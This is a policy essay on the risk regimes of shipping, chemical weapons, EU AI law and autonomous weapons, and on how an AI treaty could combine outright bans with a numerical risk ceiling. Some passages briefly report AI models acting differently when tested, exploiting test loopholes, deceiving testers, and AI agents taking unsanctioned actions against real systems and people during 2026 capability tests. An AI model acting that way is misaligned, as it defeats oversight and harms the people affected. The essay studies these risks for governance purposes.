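The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses a scheme much closer to HSE's triangle. Governments use this scheme, called Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), to decide which safety rules to adopt. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the scheme partly to the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Britain proposed the scheme to IMO in 1993, and IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002.

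Analysts identify the hazards of a type of ship and estimate the risk from each. They then list possible safety measures, compare their costs and benefits, and make recommendations. The guidelines sort risks into intolerable, ALARP and negligible bands. An appendix gives upper limits on the yearly risk of death for crew and passengers, which are the same as those HSE uses for workers and the public, respectively.

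Most decisions concern the middle band, where the test is the cost of preventing one death. Suppose that a fire detection system costs $50,000 over a ship's life and prevents an average of 0.01 deaths. The gross cost is $50,000 / 0.01, or $5 million per death prevented. The system would fail under the $3 million benchmark that the guidelines had used. *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), by Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), proposed a benchmark of $8.7 million based on 2019 data, under which the system would pass. IACS members set technical standards for ships and inspect them.

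The result also depends on what the analyst counts. If the system saves $25,000 in damaged cargo, the net cost falls to $2.5 million per death averted, and the system passes even the old benchmark. Germany and IACS recommended considering the gross figure first, because economic benefits add another source of uncertainty. A government that favours a measure could also count that measure's side benefits more generously than those of rival measures.

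To rank hazards, analysts add a score for severity to a score for frequency. Both scores are logarithmic, so each extra point represents a tenfold increase:

severity = 3 + log₁₀(deaths)

frequency = 6 + log₁₀(accidents per ship-year)

An accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 ship-years scores 6 for severity and 1 for frequency, a total of 7. An accident that kills one person every 100 ship-years also scores 7, with 3 for severity and 4 for frequency. The method treats a rare disaster and a frequent small accident as equal if they cause the same average number of deaths per ship-year. Germany and IACS also proposed warning analysts not to discard catastrophic events merely because they are extremely rare and have left no data.

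An intolerable score means that IMO's member governments should change the rules, but they still have to agree on the change, and the score alone does not make any ship illegal. An expert group reviews the studies, and national inspectors check ships against the resulting rules. The main safety convention exempts warships.

IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) credits studies from the 2000s with making bulk carriers safer, and cites later reviews reporting that the risk fell as the studies had predicted. IACS is not neutral, since it carried out some of the studies itself, but outsiders can check such forecasts against shipping casualty records.

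Even with those records, governments disagreed. In 2002 IMO decided to require double side walls on new bulk carriers, after early studies supported them. Greece then submitted a comparative study that cast doubt on their advantage, and in 2004 IMO made the second wall optional. An AI agreement would face similar disputes over competing studies, without a record of past disasters to help settle them.

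### Chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to combining a categorical ban with a numerical limit below it. Article I forbids its 193 parties to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". The ban has no exception for military necessity or for weapons that a party shows are unlikely to cause harm.

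Under the ban, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Chlorine that is legal in a water treatment plant becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a barrel bomb. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented, so a state cannot escape the ban by altering a molecule.

Besides banning chemical weapons, the convention sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine does not have to declare this production.

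Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. The convention does not limit how much of these chemicals a country may produce for peaceful purposes. A plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare it, and a site that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to international inspection. These figures work like a compute threshold that triggers an audit.

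None of these quantities is a probability. Negotiators did not derive the one-tonne limit from an acceptable number of deaths, and a tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people. The limit is useful because it leaves enough for legitimate work and because inspectors can compare it with what they find. Copies of an AI model are much harder to count, since the owner can make more in minutes and store them anywhere.

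The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to declared sites. Any party can also request a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile. But Syria, which joined in 2013, used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to UN and OPCW investigators.

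The exceptions in the Chemical Weapons Convention are narrow. Police may use tear gas for riot control, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. A state can also leave the convention with 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. They include social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

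Not all of these bans are purely categorical. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator therefore has to estimate how likely significant harm is before deciding whether the ban applies.

Below the bans, the Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Article 9(5) requires developers to reduce risks until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and control the ones they cannot eliminate. Article 9 also requires developers to test systems against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but developers define the numbers themselves. If one recruitment tool wrongly rejected 2% of qualified applicants and another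 rejected 5%, both developers could call the remaining risk acceptable, and a regulator who disagreed would have no figure in the Act to cite.

Developers assess many high-risk systems for compliance themselves before selling them. Independent bodies assess some others, including certain biometric systems and many medical devices. National authorities can investigate afterwards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most other rules. General-purpose models come under separate duties and a code of practice.

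The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 5 forbids police from using live facial recognition in public except to find a kidnapping victim, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. Even then, they normally need permission first from a court or an independent authority. For high-risk systems, a national authority can temporarily waive the usual assessment for "exceptional reasons" such as public security. Unlike HSE, the Act lists the grounds for its exception and specifies who decides.

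The lower tier has no enforcement record. The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so regulators have not yet decided what residual risk is acceptable.

### Autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Many favour a two-tier agreement that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and any use of autonomous weapons against people. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives, under human supervision and within limits on the area and duration of use. The proposal does not set a tolerable number of mistaken attacks.

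The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for binding rules by 2026. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. Mother Jones reported that nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but that the United States, Israel and Russia objected.

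The conference agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Any rules countries propose by 2028 could still be voluntary. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

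### What the regimes share, and where the parties disagreed about the risk

In the older regimes, governments set limits on things they could measure or estimate from experience. Inspectors can measure radiation doses and quantities of chemical weapons. Risk estimates are based partly on past casualties for ships and on the known failure rates of parts for reactors. The EU had no comparable basis for a general limit on AI risk, and its law sets no such limit.

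The regimes that use probabilities mostly exclude military activities. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civilian power plants, the shipping convention exempts warships, and the EU AI Act excludes military AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention does bind armies and is the only one of the six with a permanent international inspectorate. An AI agreement that copied the usual military exemption would have a large gap, since a developer can sell the same model to a hospital and an army.

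The parties to most of these regimes agreed on the basic danger. Nobody doubted that nerve agents kill, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could concentrate on inspections and trade. In radiation protection, scientists dispute whether very small doses cause cancer at all. France's Academy of Sciences questioned the assumption that risk is proportional to dose in 2005, and President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider it in 2025. But scientists agree that high doses are dangerous, partly because of studies of atomic bomb survivors, and regulators could extrapolate from that evidence to low doses as a precaution.

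Disagreement about the risk goes deepest in the talks on autonomous weapons, where participants dispute both the rules and whether the technology makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. The ICRC warns that such weapons can be unpredictable, while the United States has argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and reduce civilian deaths. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons by consensus in 1995, so the consensus requirement alone does not explain the failure in Geneva.

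Of the six, the EU AI Act is the only binding law whose negotiators were deeply divided over the risk itself. Some lawmakers wanted strict duties for the most capable models, while France, Germany and Italy feared that such duties would hold back European companies. The EU could still pass the law because its procedure does not give each government a veto. An agreement among rival states would probably have no such procedure, and a state that rejected the risk estimates could refuse to sign.

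## The upper tier: what an AI agreement would prohibit outright

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans substances that an inspector can find and weigh. The drafters of an AI agreement would first have to decide whether to ban particular uses of AI systems, system behaviors, capabilities, or development work. The choice affects how early an inspector can detect a breach and how much harmless activity becomes illegal.

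### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

A use ban restricts what people may do with an AI system. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, lists several such bans that had notable support but not full consensus. One would prohibit using AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs. The same software would remain legal for counting passengers in a railway station. The authorities can usually detect a breach only after the surveillance has begun.

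A behaviour ban prohibits an AI system from doing certain things, whoever runs it. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples. A capability ban is stricter because it also covers systems that could do these things but never have.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists, produced a list that mixes these types. The scientists who called for red lines at its Beijing meeting in March 2024 included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

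- be capable of self-copying or self-improvement unless people expressly approve and take part
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
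- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The bans on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception cover abilities. The ban on power covers a behaviour, and the ban on weapons mainly covers an effect on the people who use the system. The other four bans depend on the ban on deception, because a regulator cannot enforce them against a system that hides what it can do.

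Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, but the call names no specific ban. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, describes it as a call for categorical prohibitions on what an AI system may be built or used to do. Critics objected that most items on the campaign's separate list of examples have no clear point at which a system crosses the line, which makes them look like ordinary targets for regulation. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, replied that the call was intentionally broad and that the exact wording must come from negotiation. Broad wording helps attract signatures, but it postpones the decisions governments are most likely to disagree on.

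*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty whose Article I prohibits parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, or permitting activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test a finished system against that definition without running the risk the treaty is meant to prevent.

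Under the treaty, the parties presume that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The main limits are 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model and 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the treaty. An inspector who finds an unauthorised training run above these limits therefore does not have to show what the model can do or what its developer intended.

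Defining the ban by computation makes it easier to enforce but also covers harmless projects. A medical model that needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body granted an exemption. The limit would also weaken over time as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years. For this reason, the draft would also ban some research into better algorithms.

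### What governments outside the United States and China have banned

National rules follow a different pattern from the international proposals. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. They call these places middle powers because they have influence over how people use AI but host no developer of the most advanced models. In a mixture of laws, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, they found 127 prohibitions:

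- 90 concern a use of AI
- 24 concern a capability
- 13 concern an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result however it comes about.

The international debate concentrates on capabilities, which a regulator can test before release. Use bans usually take effect only after someone has misused a system. About half of the use bans (roughly 45) are legally binding, compared with about a fifth of the capability bans (roughly five).

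None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Rules against losing control of AI differ widely. Under the United Arab Emirates' ethics guidance, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, while an assessment framework in New South Wales covers emergency shutdown and limits on self-replication.

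Detection is weakest for the bans that most resemble an upper tier. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way of detecting a breach. Many of these are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. Across all 127 prohibitions, only about eight provide for a monitor other than the regulated party.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice largely cannot provide the basis for an international agreement on red lines. The counts support that conclusion for capability bans, with some qualifications. The study leaves out military and national security rules and all rules in the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. It also counts only rules that address AI, so it omits general laws against making biological weapons. In many of the jurisdictions studied, someone who used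 AI to make such a weapon would still be breaking the law, but the developer of a model that could help might not be.

Some of the experts in London proposed closing that gap without a new treaty, by having international courts extend the conventions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI. These conventions have wide support, but they were written for states and weapons, so a court would still have to decide when a general-purpose model counts as assistance.

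### From a harm to a verdict

To enforce a ban on a capability, a regulator has to get from a general fear to a decision about a particular model. For serious help with biological weapons, the steps could look like this:

1. The harm to prevent is an epidemic that someone starts deliberately with a pathogen they could not have made without AI.
2. The prohibited object is a model that gives people without training in biology serious help in making such a pathogen.
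3. The observable indicator is that people with the model succeed at relevant laboratory work more often than people without it.
4. The test is an uplift study, in which researchers give two groups the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.
5. The standard of proof states how certain the regulator must be and which side has to provide the evidence.
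6. The verdict is that the model is legal or illegal.

Tests in which volunteers use an AI model on a harmless task can misestimate the risk of misuse, because the task may be easier or harder than making a pathogen and the volunteers may be less determined than terrorists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends analyzing the whole chain from capability to harm, including who uses the model and how well potential targets can defend themselves. A regulator enforcing a prohibition can skip the later parts of that chain, because the ban applies however unlikely misuse is.

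The scope of a ban also depends on how it describes what is prohibited. The Beijing text refers to the ability to "design" weapons of mass destruction. A model that helped a novice grow and store a known pathogen might not be helping to design one, although the text's reference to the Biological Weapons Convention could bring it under the ban. The version discussed in London would forbid any response containing information that can help malicious actors develop such weapons, and it mentions blocking protein sequences that someone could use to make a biological agent. Read literally, it could stop a vaccine researcher from obtaining a sequence that is useful for both vaccines and weapons.

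### Why "meaningful uplift" does not settle a case

Developers and regulators often describe the forbidden degree of help as "meaningful uplift". Suppose 200 volunteers take part in an uplift study, half of them with access to the model. The task is completed by 10 of the 100 volunteers who have the model and 5 of the 100 who don't.

The regulator can correctly say that the model doubled the success rate, and the developer can correctly say that it helped only 5 people in 100. A study of this size also gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the model might not help anyone, or it might enable about one person in eight to succeed who would otherwise have failed. A judge cannot tell from the word "meaningful" which of these figures to use.

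A numerical limit would help, but the treaty would also have to say who must prove whether a model reaches it. Suppose the treaty bans any model that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more. If the regulator has to prove that the model reaches this limit, the model is legal, because the best estimate is only 5 points. If the developer has to prove that the model stays below the limit, it is illegal, because the interval extends to 12 points. The developer could run a larger study, but if the success rates stayed the same, it would need about 212 volunteers in each group to bring the top of the interval below 10 points.

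The treaty would also have to say what the comparison group may use. If that group may use last year's AI model, a dangerous ability can build up without any breach. Five successive models could each raise the success rate by 4 points and pass, even though together they had raised it by 20. Comparing every model with a fixed set of older tools would prevent this. However, experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems* expected that measuring what people can do without AI would become harder as people came to use AI in most of their work. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers just to measure the baseline.

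Governments have little experience with human uplift testing. Schwab and colleagues found it in only two of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and one in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its methods.

In a discussion of psychological manipulation, several of the experts in London argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could mean that governments never act on some harms. Manipulation can work slowly and affect people differently, so a short study may miss it. Numerical tests work better for laboratory tasks than for manipulation.

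### Who must prove what

The Beijing signatories placed the burden on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS lists rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this.

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence that a system complies, but it needs an exact definition of what the system must never do. Nobody has such a definition of "help with a weapon", and the opacity of today's models is a further obstacle.

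Empirical evaluations provide only statistical evidence. If testers make 30,000 attempts to obtain dangerous instructions from a model and fail every time, they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 1 in 10,000 per attempt. If users make a million similar attempts in a year, as many as 100 could still succeed. The real number could be higher, because attackers may find methods the testers did not try.

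A quantitative guarantee would openly state the maximum acceptable failure rate. A ban that omits this number still needs one in its standard of proof, because a regulator who accepts a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would enforce the same sentence very differently from one who demands 1 in 10 million. If the treaty did not specify the figure, each country could choose its own.

Even if the standard of proof includes a number, that number limits only the chance that a system does something forbidden. Unlike a risk ceiling, it does not set how many deaths society will tolerate. It also stays the same whatever the system's benefits, so the developer of a model that might cure cancer would have to provide the same proof as the developer of a video game.

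Statistical evidence is also unreliable if a model behaves differently during tests. The report on the London meeting says researchers have already observed this in advanced systems. The Beijing ban on deception addresses the problem in principle, but a model that deceived its testers well enough would also pass a test for deception, so a developer would need evidence that does not depend on the model's answers.

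Such evidence is easier to provide for some bans than for others. *Open Problems* describes an approach close to a hybrid limit, in which Touzet and colleagues would combine deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. At present, a deterministic guarantee is more realistic for a system's surroundings than for the model itself. An inspector can check that an AI system has no connection to a missile launcher, but cannot check every answer a chatbot might give.

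### Banning possession or release

If the rule is that no system "should be able" to do something, a model becomes illegal as soon as it acquires the ability. The experts in London sometimes proposed a weaker rule. They would bar a system from public release if it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of many users, but its developer could apparently keep it.

A ban on possession covers dangers that arise before release, when someone could steal the model or it could cause harm while its developer tests it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, and a ban on release would not have applied to any of them.

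Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they could accidentally break a ban on possessing models with certain abilities. An agreement would need a procedure for this, such as a duty to stop work, report the discovery and delete the model within a fixed period. A possession ban would also prevent defensive uses. For example, a government might want a model that can attack computer networks to find weaknesses in the networks of its own hospitals and power stations.

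A ban on releasing a model without safeguards raises fewer of these problems, but it is an if-then commitment written as a ban. "Nobody may release a model with ability X without safeguard Y" means the same as "if a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place before release".

Drafters could accidentally turn a possession ban into a rule of this kind. If inspectors tested a model with its safeguards on, a developer could escape the ban by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, even though the ability would remain and someone might recover it. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require tests that bypass or remove the safeguards.

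### What belongs in the upper tier

Negotiators need a reason to choose a prohibition over a risk ceiling. Four conditions together make a strong case for one:

- The harm would be irreversible, so nobody could repair it afterwards.
- Its reach would be global, including countries that had refused to allow the activity.
- Analysts can describe a plausible route to the harm but have no credible estimate of its probability.
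- Most of the people at risk have not consented and have no practical way to refuse.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* appeals to the first of these conditions when it warns of harms that could become "widespread, irreversible, and destabilising". None of the conditions is enough by itself to justify a prohibition. Governments allow many new technologies whose risks nobody can yet estimate, and they allow driving even though it endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

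An AI system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision is a clear case for the upper tier. A nuclear war would be irreversible and would affect countries that had no part in it. The people at risk would have no say, and there is no operating record for estimating how often such a system would launch by mistake. A government that accepted the ban would give up only some speed and perhaps some ability to retaliate after losing its leaders. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Future Society notes that human control of military AI remains difficult to verify, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an officer is reviewing the machine's recommendation or merely approving it.

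Whether to prohibit AI that improves itself is disputed. Some experts in London supported an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour) in real time without human involvement. They feared that such systems could improve faster than people could understand or control them. If people permanently lost control as a result, the harm would be irreversible and global. Nobody has a credible estimate of how likely this is, and most of humanity has not been asked whether they accept the risk.

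Other participants pointed out that developers already use AI to train and improve AI. Because the process is continuous, any threshold would look arbitrary. The proposed wording is also too broad, since it would cover a spam filter that updates its own weights after each message, even though the filter's mistakes are local and an engineer can restore an earlier version.

Self-improvement meets all four conditions only in an extreme form, where a system repeatedly builds more capable successors without human approval at each stage. The Beijing text comes close to prohibiting this form by banning self-improvement without "explicit human approval and assistance", but a company could comply by having an employee approve every new version without examining it. A workable ban would have to specify what the employee must check and when they must refuse approval. AI tools that help researchers write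 code or design experiments do not meet the conditions as long as people review the results, so they belong in the lower tier.

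## The lower tier: setting and estimating a tolerable residual risk

A system that falls outside every prohibition still has to meet the risk ceiling. Negotiators would have to agree on a number for the ceiling, what that number measures and how developers should estimate a system's risk.

### What the number has to specify

A risk limit of "1 in 1,000" means almost nothing unless we know what it covers and for how long. If it covered each conversation with a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day, it would allow a million disasters a day. If it covered all the world's AI systems together over a century, it would allow about a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per year. The ceiling in the invented regime is more specific, because it applies to each system for one year and counts only events that kill 1,000 people or more. But the drafters would have to settle several other points before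 an inspector could apply it.

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but not the only one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that people may tolerate a different level of risk if the measure is quality of life instead of lives lost. A ceiling set in money would be awkward in an international agreement, since damage that a rich country could repair might be catastrophic for a poor one.

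The ceiling must also specify which routes to the harm it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, roughly the sum of the separate limits, later replaced them. If an AI agreement set separate limits of 1 in 1,000 each for pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would allow a total risk of about 3 in 1,000.

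Industries measure risk over different periods. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, this allows one such failure every 20 years. Nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but a terrorist could need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a one-year limit would miss the attack. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone can download their files and the developer cannot recall them. For these models, a limit on the risk over the model's whole life would make more sense.

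American nuclear rules also limit the area in which risk is counted, to within 1 mile of a plant for individuals and 50 miles for the wider population. An AI ceiling would probably have to cover the whole world, because a company's users and their victims can be anywhere.

Drafters would also have to define causation. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. On its own, that test would make a developer responsible for a vast number of remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only direct ones. Deaths in an attack planned with the model would count, but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

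A risk ceiling for each model is simple to apply, but a developer could release two specialised models instead of one general model and receive twice the allowance. A global ceiling prevents this, but someone then has to divide it among developers.

Finally, the ceiling can apply to total risk or to marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. A marginal limit should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues note that the same percentage increase means far more deaths for heart attacks than for shark attacks.

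### Three ways to choose the level

Regulators in other industries have generally set a tolerable level of risk by looking at risks people already accept, copying another industry's limit, or comparing costs with benefits.

Driving is a common example of an accepted risk, but it is weak evidence of what people would accept from an AI disaster that killed thousands at once, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, and a crash rarely kills more than a few people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a closer comparison in 1983, when it compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, the competing way to generate electricity. But a general-purpose AI model has no single competitor that provides the same benefits.

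Most regulators seem to have copied their limit on individual risk, and many use the same one, a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Limits for large accidents vary far more. A 2020 survey by Ehrhart and others, which Koessler and colleagues cite, found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

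| Yearly probability of 1,000 deaths | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

An activity with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing 1,000 people would be acceptable under the British figures and a hundred times too dangerous under the Swiss ones. A developer could therefore cite British transport as a precedent for accepting a risk that a critic could reject by citing Swiss tunnels.

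Some of the variation may come from how fast a limit falls as deaths increase. For example, a regulator might set a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 10 people. If the limit falls in inverse proportion to deaths, it reaches 1 in 10 million at 1,000 deaths. If it falls with the square of deaths, it reaches 1 in a billion. Two regulators with the same limit for accidents that kill 10 people could therefore have limits that differ a hundredfold for accidents that kill 1,000.

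The survey is more useful for ruling numbers out. Its most lenient acceptable level, 1 in a million, is a thousand times stricter than the invented regime's 1 in 1,000. Anyone who proposed 1 in 1,000 for AI could not claim to follow industrial practice and would have to argue that AI's benefits justify an exception.

Such an argument would need a cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have done systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as a measure of benefit to society, and applied the ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it had good data and an excellent safety record. If airlines caused one death for every $1 billion of revenue, for example, a shipping business with annual revenue of $200 million would be allowed one death every five years.

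The same ratio would allow an AI company with revenue of $50 billion to cause an average of 50 deaths a year, equivalent to a 5% chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The company could increase its allowance by selling more, even if its products did little good. Koessler and colleagues add that revenue may not reflect some of AI's largest benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries.

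*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative it discusses is robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, rather than calculating a single best answer. This could help a government choose between releasing a model and delaying it, but it would not produce a ceiling on residual risk.

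Experts have not settled on a method. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts generally wanted thresholds to have a justification but did not agree on what it should be. They tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), and almost a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical. They most firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), and also opposed leaving the task to governments alone (−0.42).

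### Figures proposed for AI

Proposals for AI have mostly described the form of a risk ceiling without giving a number. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage should not rise by more than a given number of percentage points, but they specify neither figure. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set these figures, but encourage companies to start experimenting.

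Raman and colleagues are more specific about the danger, but not about its probability. They propose that a model crosses the intolerable threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" for planning and carrying out an attack than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Their threshold for cyberattacks is enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated ones. They define "substantial" only as more than detectable. They also sketch numerical thresholds, such as a given percentage increase in the likelihood of losing control of AI, but the percentages are placeholders.

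They explain that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice's chance of using it successfully were close to zero, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably. They therefore set the thresholds low, and suggest that for open-weight models a threshold could be halfway to the ability of a human expert. This is a reasonable response to ignorance, but the resulting thresholds limit capability, so a developer could comply with all of them without knowing whether the remaining risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

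Company policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully or partly in numbers. The framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define severe harm.

None of these proposals includes a tolerable probability of human extinction. One of the few published figures comes from the atomic bomb project. The physicist Arthur Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. He is not known to have justified that level. An AI agreement that adopted it would have to specify whether it applied to each model or to all models together.

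### Estimating the risk that remains

Analysts often use an event tree to estimate the risk of a rare disaster. An event tree divides the route to the harm into steps and gives each a probability. Fault trees work backward from a failure to its possible causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to apply both methods to a complex system.

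Suppose that 10 groups a year try to use an AI model to start an epidemic. A group has to get past the model's safeguards, obtain a pathogen, grow enough of it and release it effectively, and the outbreak then has to kill at least 1,000 people. If each of these five steps has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the expected number of disasters is:

10 × (1/10)⁵ = 1/10,000 per year

Without the safeguards it would be 1 in 1,000, exactly at the ceiling.

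The six inputs require different kinds of evidence. Testers can estimate how often the safeguards fail by trying to defeat them. An uplift study can show how much the model helps with laboratory work, and past epidemics provide some information about the number of deaths. Estimating the number of groups is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. Neither companies nor governments could complete the calculation alone because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know most about their models' abilities and use, while governments know most about attackers and society's weak points.

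Test results may not carry over to normal use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models behave differently when tested and increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests. A safeguard that fails in 1 in 10 attempts by testers may also fail more often against attackers with more time.

Incident data work best for frequent, smaller harms. Raman and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed. A similar calculation could cover bad medical advice from a chatbot. If 1 in a million answers is dangerously wrong, 1 in 100 of those leads to an injury, and users ask 100 million medical questions a year, the expected result is one injury a year. A regulator could compare that figure with hospital records.

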